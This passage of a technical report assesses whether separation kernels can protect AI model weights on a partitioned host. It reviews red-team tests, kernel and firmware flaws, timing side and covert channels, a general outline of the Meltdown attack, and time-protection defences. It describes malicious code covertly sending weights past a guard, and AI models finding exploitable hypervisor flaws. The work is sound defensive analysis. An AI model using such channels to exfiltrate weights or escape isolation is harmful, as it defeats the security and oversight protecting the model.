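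It is unclear how much of the separation kernel has such proofs. Security Point Break reports that the kernel and the chip's permanent startup code are written in SPARK. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, which describes the work up to 2022, refers more narrowly to verified components of an isolation kernel. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it has a reason to present the project favourably, but it quotes NVIDIA's engineers by name. One of them says he needed proof that critical parts of his operating system match a model, as well as proof that they have no runtime errors.

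The difference between these kinds of proof matters for model weights because a kernel could be free of runtime errors and still map one partition's memory into another. The mapping would be a mistake, but a valid operation. To rule that out, someone has to specify isolation and prove that the code provides it. The public accounts of NVIDIA's kernel don't describe a noninterference theorem like seL4's, and outsiders can't rerun its proofs as they can seL4's.

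SPARK code can also call routines in C or assembly language. Mitic explains in AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) that the tools prove that such a call meets its conditions, but engineers have to test what the routine does. Hardware is another limit. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) recounts how security researchers set out to attack NVIDIA's SPARK firmware and instead found a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set.

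Even if the kernel is perfect, the proofs leave out a lot of firmware. The GSP's resource manager, which carries out the driver's commands, is a large closed program. A partition that needs access to all of the GPU's memory must still be trusted, however well the kernel isolates it from its neighbours. Other startup and security firmware can also have flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-33187 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in SROOT, a component of NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer, that could let an attacker with privileged access reach protected areas of the chip. The entry doesn't mention separation kernels.

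NVIDIA's work still weakens the claim that MILS belongs only in aircraft and defence systems. The largest maker of AI accelerators chose the design for its own firmware and uses it at very high volume, where the draft SL5 standard calls for isolation to be enforced. But NVIDIA hasn't yet given buyers evidence they can check.

### Graphics processors on aircraft

Aircraft have used graphics processors for decades, mainly to draw cockpit displays. The main safety concern is an incorrect image that looks plausible, such as an artificial horizon frozen in a level position. Display manufacturers usually can't inspect the design of a commercial graphics chip, so they restrict what software can make it do and check its output. For example, a separate monitor can compare critical symbols on the screen with the flight data.

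The industry group Khronos publishes restricted graphics interfaces for safety-critical systems, OpenGL SC and, since 2022, Vulkan SC. The restrictions make the driver much smaller. With Vulkan SC, developers compile the GPU's programs in advance and fix memory needs early, which removes the compiler and much of the memory management from the running system. Specialist suppliers such as CoreAVI sell drivers for these interfaces with the evidence that DO-178C requires, up to level A.

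AI companies could use the same idea to serve a model, but CUDA and PyTorch are built around the flexibility that these interfaces remove. Checking a cockpit symbol also doesn't show whether a chip is leaking data.

The certificates for INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS don't cover a data-centre accelerator or its driver. An integrator could still run Linux and NVIDIA's driver inside a PikeOS partition. The PikeOS certificate would then support the claim that the partition's software can't escape through the kernel's interfaces, but the integrator would have to show that the GPU can't use DMA to access memory outside the partition.

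### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to run a separation kernel on a real AI server, assign all the accelerators to one partition, and run a large model for several weeks. Its speed could then be compared with the same server's speed under ordinary Linux. ASGARD's results suggest that the slowdown could be small, but ASGARD used a phone-class accelerator and had none of the PCIe switches and fast network cards of an AI host.

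An outside team should then receive full control of the driver's partition and try to read a secret in the key-release partition. It should also test the hardware with a device that sends DMA requests to every address and through every switch. If any requests got through, the kernel's developers could learn whether they can fix the fault by changing a setting or whether it lies in hardware they can't correct. The team should repeat the test after a reset and a firmware update, because an assignment that holds at startup may fail later.

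NVIDIA could answer several other questions without an experiment. It could let independent reviewers read the CUDA code that encrypts weights, list the firmware that can read the protected memory, and publish any isolation property it has proved for its separation kernel. If the list were short and the property covered all the firmware on it, an AI company would have good reason to trust the accelerator more than the host. If the closed resource manager can read all the protected memory, the secrecy of the weights still depends on a large program that only NVIDIA can inspect.

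## How separation kernels have fared under attack

The partitioned AI host needs a kernel that keeps partitions isolated even when an attacker controls everything inside one of them. Certification laboratories and the NSA have tested kernels for this, but they have published little about their methods. Most of the public evidence comes from a US military research programme and from flaws that outside researchers have found in related products.

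### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to see whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the work on two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot autonomous helicopter. DARPA hired a red team of professional penetration testers, who broke into the original helicopter within an hour through configuration mistakes and memory errors in third-party software. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues).

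Each aircraft has a flight computer, which moves the controls, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground and runs the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4 in stages. They first put all the existing Linux software into one virtual machine, which added no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines, and finally rewrote the critical parts as small separate programs. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, which everyone expected an attacker could take over.

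In the later trials, the red team had the source code and all the design documents, and the engineers gave it full administrator access to the camera's onboard virtual machine. The team could do what it wanted inside the virtual machine but couldn't get out. In February 2017 it repeated the attack during a flight over Arizona and added a second attack from an infected USB device. DARPA reports that two test pilots were on board. The attackers compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight. In its final report, the red team wrote that it had found no failure of isolation in the formally verified components.

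This is the best public test of the central MILS claim, because the attackers began with complete control of one partition and knew the whole design. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, because the in-flight attackers were trying to interfere with the aircraft, and a helicopter that leaks data can still fly safely. The designers did want to keep cryptographic keys secret, but seL4's proofs don't cover timing channels. Cofer and colleagues don't report how many people attacked the final vehicles or for how long. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the trial.

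It is also unclear how much the proofs contributed to the red team's failure. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. Klein and colleagues list only two versions of seL4 that had current proofs at the time, both for 32-bit Arm. The version that could run virtual machines had only the proof that the code matches its specification. If the rebuilt computer kept its x86 processor, the red team failed against a kernel without a proof for that processor, and the result would support small kernels and careful partitioning more than verification.

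*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that would threaten a drone protected only by the HACMS approach. HACMS excluded radio jamming and attackers who had stolen an authorised user's identity.

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Nobody succeeded, and Heiser (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had comprehensively defeated the hackers. But a conference leaves little time for research, and anyone who already had a working attack on seL4 could probably have sold it for far more than the prestige of succeeding at DEF CON was worth.

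### Flaws in software around the kernel

In 2019 the security company Armis found eleven flaws, which it named URGENT/11, in IPnet, a network stack used in VxWorks. VxWorks is Wind River's real-time operating system, and more than two billion devices use it. According to Armis (2019), six of the flaws let an attacker run code on a device remotely and take complete control of it without any action by its user. Wind River had acquired IPnet with the company Interpeak in 2006.

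Interpeak had also supplied IPnet to other vendors, so some of the flaws reached their systems. *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists versions of INTEGRITY from 2003 to 2006 and two versions of ENEA's OSE. The INTEGRITY entry is for Green Hills' general-purpose system and doesn't mention INTEGRITY-178B.

It is less clear whether URGENT/11 affected the certified versions of VxWorks. Wind River sells VxWorks 653, which implements ARINC 653 partitions, and a separate Cert Edition. Armis wrote that the flaws affected neither, but CISA lists the multicore edition of VxWorks 653, version 3, as affected, and CERT NZ's *'Urgent 11' vulnerabilities in VxWorks operating systems* says it may be. None of these notices describes an escape from a VxWorks 653 partition.

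The Interpeak software in INTEGRITY had other flaws. NVD's *CVE-2019-7713* describes a memory error in a remote-login server on INTEGRITY 5.0.4, and NVD's *CVE-2019-7715* describes a leak of memory addresses from the same server. Again, these flaws are in the general-purpose product.

Safety certification didn't prevent a memory-allocation flaw in QNX, a microkernel system that many cars use. QNX's owner, BlackBerry, disclosed the flaw in 2021. It was in the system's C library, the collection of basic routines that programs share, and it affected an early release of QNX OS for Safety, the safety-certified edition. SYSGO, the vendor of PikeOS, writes in *PikeOS not affected by calloc() Function Vulnerability* that its product was not affected by this kind of flaw. SYSGO adds that PikeOS's partitions would keep attackers from getting in through an insecure guest system.

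On the seven-partition host, a flaw in the network stack would give an attacker control of the request-handling partition but not the kernel. A flaw in a shared C library could be worse, because the trusted partitions for key release, loading and the guard might all use it, and an attacker could then exploit the same flaw in each. The designer would have to give these partitions different libraries or check the shared one as carefully as the kernel.

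Patches also reach these products slowly. In December 2020, about a year and a half after the disclosure of URGENT/11, Armis estimated that 97% of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched.

### The dispute over the Boeing 787

In September 2018, a researcher at the security company IOActive found a publicly accessible Boeing server that held aircraft software, including some from the 787's Crew Information System/Maintenance System, a unit made by Honeywell. IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) reports memory errors in several of the unit's programs and weak checks in its VxWorks kernel that could let a program gain extra privileges. IOActive argued that an attacker could reach the avionics network through this unit, possibly starting from the passenger entertainment system.

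Boeing and Honeywell confirmed that the flaws were in the code, but they couldn't build a working attack. Boeing said it had tested the scenarios in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that other defences in the network stopped them (ABC7 Chicago, *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says*, 2019). Boeing also complained that IOActive had used rudimentary tools on one part of the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration said it was satisfied with the assessment.

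IOActive had no aircraft to test on. It wrote that Boeing wouldn't give it the version number of the tested software or details of the tests and defences, even after the two signed an agreement. The flaws are real, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone could have exploited them.

Neither side claimed that a separation kernel had failed. The maintenance unit ran VxWorks 6.2, an ordinary version without ARINC 653 partitions or certification for avionics. According to IOActive (2020), the 787's main avionics platform, which runs many aircraft functions on shared computers, uses VxWorks 653 for partitioning.

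The case still matters for an AI host because it shows how an uncertified computer can sit next to a partitioned one. A server's management controller is in a similar position, outside every partition.

### Flaws in the kernels themselves

The clearest published finding against a kernel designed for certification came from an attempted security proof. Zhao and colleagues wrote a formal specification that followed ARINC 653 exactly, and their security proofs failed because of covert channels in the standard. They then compared the specification with the code of three kernels. In VxWorks 653 version 2.2, they found four of the six covert channels they had identified and thought a fifth was possible. They rated three of the six as high risk because these come directly from the standard, so even a tested kernel that followed it perfectly would contain them.

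seL4 has had kernel flaws in configurations that its proofs don't cover. The project's release notes for version 13.0.0, from 2024, describe a mistake that let a program with certain rights over a virtual processor crash the entire system. It affected only multicore Arm machines running seL4 as a hypervisor. An Arm-based AI host would need both features, so it would run the kind of configuration in which this flaw appeared.

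In a 2026 article, Heiser writes that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. Lynx makes both a separation kernel, LynxSecure, and an ordinary real-time system. Heiser cites a general database without naming individual flaws, so the remark doesn't show that any of these flaws broke a separation kernel.

| Case | Part that failed | Affected product | Certified or proved version? |
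|---|---|---|---|
| Original Little Bird | Configuration and third-party software | Linux-based mission computer | No |
| URGENT/11 | Network stack | VxWorks, early INTEGRITY and others | Mostly ordinary versions, but sources conflict on multicore VxWorks 653 |
| INTEGRITY login server | Remote-login program | INTEGRITY 5.0.4 | Ordinary version |
| QNX memory allocation | C library | Several QNX editions | Some had safety certification |
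| Boeing 787 | Maintenance programs and kernel checks | VxWorks 6.2 | Ordinary version |
| ARINC 653 channels | Standard and kernel design | VxWorks 653, XtratuM, POK | VxWorks 653 is designed for certification |
| seL4 crash | Kernel | Multicore Arm hypervisor version | No proof covers it |

Hardware flaws such as Spectre are a separate problem, because they can defeat a kernel that has no mistakes in it.

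### How mainstream hypervisors compare

Attackers have escaped from mainstream hypervisors in real operations. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws in VMware's hypervisors that attackers were already using. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine them to reach the host. Two months later, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own in Berlin, a researcher won $150,000 for an attack on ESXi, VMware's server hypervisor. No comparable escape from a certified separation kernel is publicly known.

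AI systems have started to find such flaws too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor that let a guest corrupt memory on the host, although the model didn't turn it into a working escape. InfoQ (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find a Linux kernel flaw dating from 2003. A remote client could use the flaw to overwrite kernel memory, which on a KVM server would also put the virtual machines at risk.

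These cases don't give a rate of escape, because nobody knows how many skilled people have tried to break each separation kernel or for how long. Counts of published vulnerabilities are easier to compare but misleading. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) counts at least 7,600 in the Linux kernel, 156 of them critical. Armis counted only 13 in VxWorks over 32 years.

Size accounts for much of the gap in published vulnerabilities between Linux and a separation kernel. Linux has about 32.4 million lines of code and roughly 0.23 published vulnerabilities per thousand lines. At the same density, a separation kernel of 10,000 lines would have two or three. Its record could therefore be almost empty even if it were no better written than Linux and had been searched just as thoroughly. This estimate is crude, since flaws aren't spread evenly through Linux and some of those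 counted were in code that has since been removed.

The smaller total helps an AI company because it leaves an attacker fewer flaws to exploit, but it isn't evidence that each line is safer. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean 10 to 30 bugs in an unproved kernel of that size. Many would be harmless, but a state attacker needs only one that breaks the isolation.

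### Sound kernels or too few testers

Supporters of separation kernels can attribute the short list of kernel flaws to good engineering. The HACMS red team, the laboratory that tested PikeOS and the NSA team that attacked INTEGRITY-178B all had good access and failed to break out. Because they attacked the isolation directly, their failures are better evidence of quality than a low count of flaws in a database.

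Sceptics can point out that few other people have tried to attack separation kernels. Armis attributed VxWorks's small number of known flaws to its closed source code and to researchers' lack of interest in such systems. Armis then reported 11 flaws at once, which suggests that few had been found before more because few people had looked than because the code was good. IOActive could study the 787's software only because Boeing had left it on a public server.

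The sceptics' explanation fits the commercial products better. Outsiders have tested them too little for the absence of published breaks to mean much, though the private tests are some evidence of security. seL4 is different because anyone can read the code and rerun the proofs. The lack of known breaks in its proved configurations is what one would expect from the proofs if their assumptions hold. The multicore crash is consistent with this, since it occurred in a configuration the proofs don't cover.

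Keeping source code secret may soon protect commercial separation kernels less. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source software and build exploits for it. An attacker who obtained a copy of one of these kernels could use such a model to search it for flaws without the source code. Defenders could do the same, but more than 99% of the flaws the model had found across different software were still unpatched when Anthropic published its report.

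### What a state could add

No public case involves a state attacking a separation kernel. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because a state with a working attack would keep it secret. Details of friendly tests can be kept secret too. In 2016 a team led by the US Department of Homeland Security remotely broke into a parked Boeing 757 within 48 hours of getting access to it. IOActive notes that the technical details stayed classified, while Boeing denied that the test had found any vulnerability in the aircraft. The 757 case isn't evidence about separation kernels in particular, but it shows why the public record can't establish what governments are able to do.

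The HACMS red team had the source code and the design documents, and in that one respect it resembled a state attacker. An SL5 adversary might get the same material by bribing an insider or breaking into the vendor. It could then buy copies of the target's server to practise on and wait years for an update that introduced a useful flaw.

The attacker would also have little reason to begin with the kernel. Most of the flaws in the published cases were in network software, libraries and neighbouring computers, which are larger and less carefully checked. On the AI host, the accelerator driver, the firmware and the guard would probably be more attractive targets. A kernel that never failed would still be useful, because the attacker would have to break the guard or find some other way out, but the kernel's good record is little evidence that those other parts are strong.

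### Testing the two explanations

An unsuccessful attack is informative only if the attackers would probably have found a flaw that was there. Suppose that *q* is the probability, before a test, that a kernel has an exploitable flaw, and *d* is the probability that the test would find it. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If *q* is 50% and a casual test has a 10% chance of success, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 47%. A failed search that had a 90% chance of success lowers it to 9%. The DEF CON challenge was probably closer to the first kind of test, and HACMS to the second, but nobody measured *d* for either.

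A company could estimate *d* by having engineers plant realistic flaws in a copy of the kernel, without telling the testers where, and counting how many the testers found. The testers would look for real flaws at the same time. If they found nearly all the planted flaws and no real ones, the kernel would look sound, but finding no real flaws would mean little if they had also missed most of the planted ones.

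AI models make this cheaper, because a company can run the same search on several kernels with the same computing budget for each. A useful comparison would include a commercial separation kernel, a proved version of seL4, an unproved multicore version and KVM. If the models found many flaws in KVM and none in any of the small kernels, size and careful engineering would explain the small kernels' records better than obscurity. If they quickly found flaws in the commercial kernel, the sceptics would be right about it. The company would have to repeat the search as models improve. In Carlini's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both less than a year old at the time, could find only a small fraction of the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found.

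Human red teams would still be useful for attacks that combine software, configuration and hardware. DARPA's later programme PROVERS, which is developing verification tools for ordinary software engineers, also uses red-team analysis to improve the tools, according to Collins Aerospace (2024). For an AI host, the sponsor should publish the team's hours, its access and the attacks it tried, along with the result. Cofer and colleagues don't give the hours for HACMS, and NIAP doesn't describe the attacks the NSA tried.

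Publishing the source code would let more people search for flaws, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look in the right place, as the 2003 Linux flaw shows. A bounty gives people a reason to look if it is large enough. RAND reported prices of up to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. An unclaimed $50,000 reward would therefore be weak evidence that the code has no flaws, because a state might pay many times as much for one.

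## Whether shared processor hardware breaks the isolation

Even a kernel with no mistakes can leave its partitions connected through shared hardware. Page tables divide the memory but not the circuits that speed up access to it. Partitions that take turns on one core share its level-1 (L1) caches, its store of recent address translations, and its branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next. Partitions on different cores usually share a larger cache, the interconnect between the cores, and the memory chips. The speed of all these parts depends on how other programs have used them.

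Giving a partition its own core doesn't fully protect it. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled a Raspberry Pi 4, whose four cores have private level-1 (L1) caches and share a level-2 (L2) cache. Their analysis identified the private L1 caches as sources of interference, along with the L2 cache, the bus and the memory. On this chip, anything in an L1 cache must also be in the L2 cache, so when one core pushes another core's data out of the L2, the data is also removed from the other core's L1.

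Sharing processor hardware causes three problems. One partition can delay another, which matters most on an aircraft. A program can leak a secret unintentionally, through a side channel. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reproduced an attack in which a spy program on one core monitored the shared cache while the encryption program GnuPG decrypted a file on another core. The cache activity showed when GnuPG squared a number, and the gaps between squarings revealed the bits of the secret key. A program can also leak a secret deliberately, through a covert channel. On the seven-partition host, malicious code in the execution partition could use a covert channel to send weights to the research tools, bypassing the guard.

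### Delay on aircraft

Suppose a flight-control program has 10 milliseconds to finish a calculation. When the other cores are idle, the calculation takes 5 milliseconds, 3 for computing and 2 for waiting on memory. If programs on other cores send so many memory requests that every wait becomes four times as long, the calculation takes 3 + 8 = 11 milliseconds. It misses its deadline even though the kernel gave the program its full time slot and no partition touched another's memory.

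Measured slowdowns can be far worse. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2018) report a twelvefold increase in running time with three interfering programs. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) slowed a task by a factor of more than 300 although it had its own core, whether or not they partitioned the shared cache. They suspected the cause was a buffer that holds data on its way from the cache to memory. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an attack that slows its victim up to tenfold, even when the cache is partitioned. The attacker floods one of the cache's banks, and the victim must wait for that bank even though its data has reserved space there.

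The aviation guidance on this problem began with CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper. European regulators adopted a version of it in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued almost the same text as AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The guidance describes an acceptable but not mandatory way to meet the rules for chips that run software at level A, B or C on two or more active cores. An applicant who follows it must identify the interference channels, verify that the chosen countermeasures work, and show that the programs together don't demand more than the chip can supply. At level C, some applicants may skip the interference analysis.

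Under the guidance, a company can test each application separately if its platform has what the FAA calls robust partitioning, in which every partition stays within its share of resources and time whatever runs on the other cores. Otherwise the company has to test all the applications together on the final hardware, and Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* points out that a change to any of them means testing them all again. Repeating all the tests after every change is impractical for AI research code, which changes far too often.

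Integrators start by assigning software to fixed cores. The FAA's guidance assumes that these assignments don't change after startup. It also excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs two programs at once, because the authorities and industry don't yet know enough about it.

INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, Green Hills' multicore kernel, also gives each core a bandwidth budget for the interconnect. The company says this can cut the worst-case running time from 13 times the single-core time to less than twice. In the flight-control example, a budget that limited memory waits to twice their original length would reduce the calculation's worst-case time to 3 + 4 = 7 milliseconds. Green Hills also recommends partitioning the shared cache, preferably in hardware, but says this is not enough by itself because the cores still compete for everything else they share.

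LDRA (2023), which makes testing tools, says that PikeOS partitions resources and processor time on multicore chips too, and that robust partitioning depends on configuring the hardware and the kernel correctly. Thales, which built a tool to measure interference between applications on PikeOS, states that multicore chips break the strict time isolation that avionics has relied on.

An AI company could tolerate some delay, since a slow answer doesn't cause a crash. But these measures only cap the delay, and a sender can signal by varying the delay below that cap. Ge and colleagues judged Intel's bandwidth limits too approximate to stop covert channels.

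The FAA also exempts graphics processors controlled by another core. But on an AI host, accelerators constantly read and write the host's memory through DMA, so their traffic could also carry signals. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) extends the aviation analysis to hardware accelerators.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected nearly every high-performance processor shipped since the mid-1990s (Lau, 2026, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*). Both exploit speculative execution. When a processor reaches a slow step, it predicts the outcome and continues, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The instruction set, which defines what software can expect from a processor, guarantees that discarded work leaves no trace in registers or memory, but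 that guarantee does not cover caches.

In general terms, Meltdown works like this:

1. A program tries to read a kernel address that the page tables forbid it to read.
2. Before the processor enforces the rule, it fetches the secret value and runs the next few instructions with it.
3. One of those instructions reads a location in the program's own memory that depends on the secret, which brings that location into the cache.
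4. The processor discards the results, but the location stays in the cache.
5. The program times a read of each possible location. The fast one reveals the secret.

In a Spectre attack, the attacker instead mistrains the branch predictor so that the victim's own code speculatively reads the secret and leaves the trace. Spectre is harder to fix because the victim has permission to read that memory.

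seL4's proofs use a model of the processor that leaves out speculation and cache timing, so neither attack contradicts them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that omissions like these weaken the confidentiality proof but not the proofs of correctness and integrity.

Kernel developers responded to Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from the page tables that are active while a program runs, which leaves the attack almost no kernel memory to read. Microsoft's *KVA Shadow Mitigating Meltdown on Windows* (2018) describes this change for Windows, and seL4 (2018) added a similar one for 64-bit x86. QNX released a Meltdown workaround along with compiler options against some forms of Spectre. seL4's developers also protected the kernel against Spectre, but warned that this did not stop programs from exploiting each other. To address that, they added optional settings that clear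 branch-prediction state on a context switch. The seL4 release list does not mark the Meltdown or Spectre protections as verified.

The seL4 group saw both attacks as cases of an older problem, because both need a timing channel to get the secret out. Heiser (2018) proposed time protection, his group's method for closing such channels between partitions, as a defence. In a 2020 post on his blog microkerneldude, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, he argued that existing processors don't give operating systems the means to close these channels completely. Time protection also can't replace the page-table fix, because in the Meltdown steps above the same program leaves the trace and reads it, so the kernel gets no chance to clear the cache in between.

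Researchers have kept finding new processor flaws. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, in which a virtual machine manipulates the branch predictor so that the host's virtualisation software leaks its own memory. In January 2026 researchers at Germany's CISPA centre disclosed StackWarp, which lets a hostile host tamper with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor through the other hardware thread of the same core. Lau writes that current confidential-computing designs from AMD, Intel and Arm include countermeasures to timing attacks but leave the timing channels open. Lau also lists proprietary model weights among the secrets at risk on shared servers.

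### Time protection

Instead of blocking attacks one at a time, Ge and colleagues proposed that the kernel either divide each shared part between partitions or reset it when they take turns:

| Shared part | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| L1 caches, address translations, branch predictor | Clears them when it switches partitions |
| Larger caches | Gives each partition its own part |
| The kernel itself | Gives each partition its own copy |
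| The time a switch takes | Waits until a fixed worst-case time has passed |
| Interrupts | Holds back those that belong to other partitions |

The kernel can divide a large cache through its choice of memory pages, because a page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". A cache has *S*/(*wP*) colours, where *S* is the cache size, *P* is the page size and *w* is the number of slots (called ways) for each set of competing addresses. A 1-megabyte cache with 16 ways and 4-kilobyte pages therefore has 16 colours. If the kernel never gives two partitions pages of the same colour, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. In the test with GnuPG, this hid the decryption from the spy completely.

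Each partition needs its own copy of the kernel because system calls also change what is in the cache. Different calls bring in different parts of the kernel, and Ge and colleagues showed that a partition could signal through its choice of call.

The fixed wait is necessary because the time needed to clear a cache varies. The processor first has to write any changed data back to memory, so a partition that changes a lot of data could delay the start of the next one. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer sets the wait for each partition. The wait has to cover the slowest possible clearing and any delay in handling the timer interrupt.

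On an x86 processor, a switch took less than 1 microsecond without protection, 30 microseconds with time protection (not counting the fixed wait), and 271 microseconds if the kernel emptied every cache. With time slots of 10 milliseconds, the fixed wait added about 0.7% overhead. Ge and colleagues then tested the benchmarks that cache partitioning had slowed the most and the least. With full protection and half the cache, the worst-affected benchmark ran 5.5% slower, while one on Arm ran 2% faster because its neighbour could no longer disturb its cache.

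The method closed the channels that Ge and colleagues tested on the Arm chip. On x86, a channel through the L2 cache remained, probably because of circuits that fetch data before a program requests it. The method also doesn't close the channel through the memory bus. Ge and colleagues assumed that only one partition runs at a time across all the cores, which would prevent deliberate signalling over the bus. On an AI host, this would leave much of the processor idle, because execution, the guard and request handling all need to run while the model answers prompts.

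### The missing hardware instruction

x86 had no instruction that cleared only the L1 caches, so Ge and colleagues' kernel had to overwrite the contents by running through a large block of data and code. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added a fence.t instruction to CVA6, an open RISC-V processor core. Fence.t saves the program's place and any changed data, resets everything in the core that software can't see, and then waits until a fixed time has passed.

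Their first version cleared only the well-known parts, such as the caches and branch predictor. It missed smaller parts that also affect timing, including circuits that generate random numbers or choose which memory request goes first. The final version therefore resets the whole core by default, except for what the program needs to continue. At 1,000 switches a second on a 1-gigahertz processor, this would take up 0.3% or 2.1% of the running time, depending on the type of L1 cache.

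CVA6 executes instructions in order, while server processors reorder them for speed and keep much more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted the instruction to a core that reorders instructions and measured an overhead of 1.0%. The hardware overhead of closing these channels therefore looks low, but neither version addresses leaks between cores running at the same time.

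The seL4 group hasn't finished proving that its kernel enforces time protection. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives a formal model in which secrets may enter the caches and the clock, as long as the kernel removes them by clearing the caches and waiting before the next partition starts. The work then stopped for lack of funding until January 2025, when Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency began supporting it, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*. The company PlanV is verifying the circuit for fence.t.

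Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the proof depends on hardware instructions because the software substitute would require a precise model of how each cache decides what to replace. Cheshire, a RISC-V platform built around CVA6, now has all the necessary features, including a large cache that the kernel can divide flexibly and clear one part at a time. Sison reported in *Verification and cross-domain communication update*, for the 2026 seL4 summit, that a new approach had removed the main reason the work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs.

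### Proving the circuits

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues at MIT put the isolation into the processor itself. Their 2024 paper, *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, requires programs on one machine to behave, as far as anyone can observe, as if each ran on its own machine with only a specified interface between them. This is close to Rushby's 1981 standard for a separation kernel, but it includes timing and applies to the circuits in every clock cycle.

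They built a small multicore RISC-V processor to meet it. Each core gets fixed turns to access memory whether it needs them or not, so heavy use by one core can't slow another. This closes the memory channel that time protection leaves open, but it wastes the turns a core doesn't use. When a protected program leaves a core, the hardware clears whatever the program left behind. The specification models this as discarding the old machine and starting a new one that receives only listed information, so it also rules out leaks that nobody has discovered yet.

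The basic design has about 2,400 lines of code, a 280-line specification and a proof of roughly 12,500 lines. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and required no change to the specification or the hand-written proof, while adding L1 caches took three to four weeks. Lau and colleagues didn't try to model all the complexities of commercial processors. The time needed to clear a core can still leak information, and they warn that making it constant might slow the processor too much.

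The group's next project deals with programs that leak secrets through their own running time, even on a machine with no other software. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves that the timing of a processor with speculation depends only on events in a published list, such as the memory addresses a program uses. Programmers can then prevent leaks through timing by keeping secrets out of those events. The processor runs a single hardware thread and a minimal instruction set, so these methods are still far from covering a server chip with dozens of cores.

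### Whole cores and whole sockets

Cloud companies can't wait for new processors, so AWS limits hardware sharing, mainly by reserving cores for each instance. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, some cheaper instances take turns on a core but never use it at the same time, and the hypervisor clears the previous customer's traces at each switch. Smaller instances may also share the level-3 cache, but an instance that fills half of a typical two-socket Intel server doesn't share it. Customers can also pay for a server of their own.

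AWS's rule against sharing cores would have prevented many known attacks, which rely on a shared core. But AWS designed the rule to stop side channels, not covert channels. Ge and colleagues consider covert channels impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where a customer's software can usually send data to the internet anyway. Software on the partitioned AI host has no such open connection, so covert channels matter much more there.

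An AI company could go further and give execution a whole socket, a separate processor chip with its own cores, caches and memory. Request handling and the research tools would run on the other socket. Accelerators do most of the arithmetic, so this might not slow the system much. Key release and loading could use execution's socket, because they finish before the model starts. If the kernel clears the socket in between, malicious code in execution can't spy on the decryption key while loading uses it.

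The sockets still share a link, and Ge and colleagues cite side-channel attacks that work between processors. The kernel would have to keep each partition's memory on its own socket and share only the pages used for ports. In many two-socket servers, half of the accelerators connect through each socket, so some of the execution partition's traffic would pass through the chip that runs the research tools.

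Moving the research tools to another machine would be simpler, since most of them don't need the accelerators. Request handling is harder to move because it passes prompts and answers to and from the model. It is also the more dangerous receiver because it controls the network card. It could run on separate hardware, as networking does on AWS's Nitro Cards. If both were moved, only trusted partitions would share the main processors with execution, and the company would depend much less on the processor maker having closed every timing channel.

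Unintentional leaks threaten the weights less than deliberate signals do. Multiplying by a matrix of weights normally uses the same memory addresses whatever the values are, so an attacker who sees only the addresses learns little about the weights. The decryption key and users' prompts are more exposed. Flaws like Meltdown, however, can reveal the contents of memory directly, which is another reason to keep untrusted programs off the machine.

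### Tests on a real server

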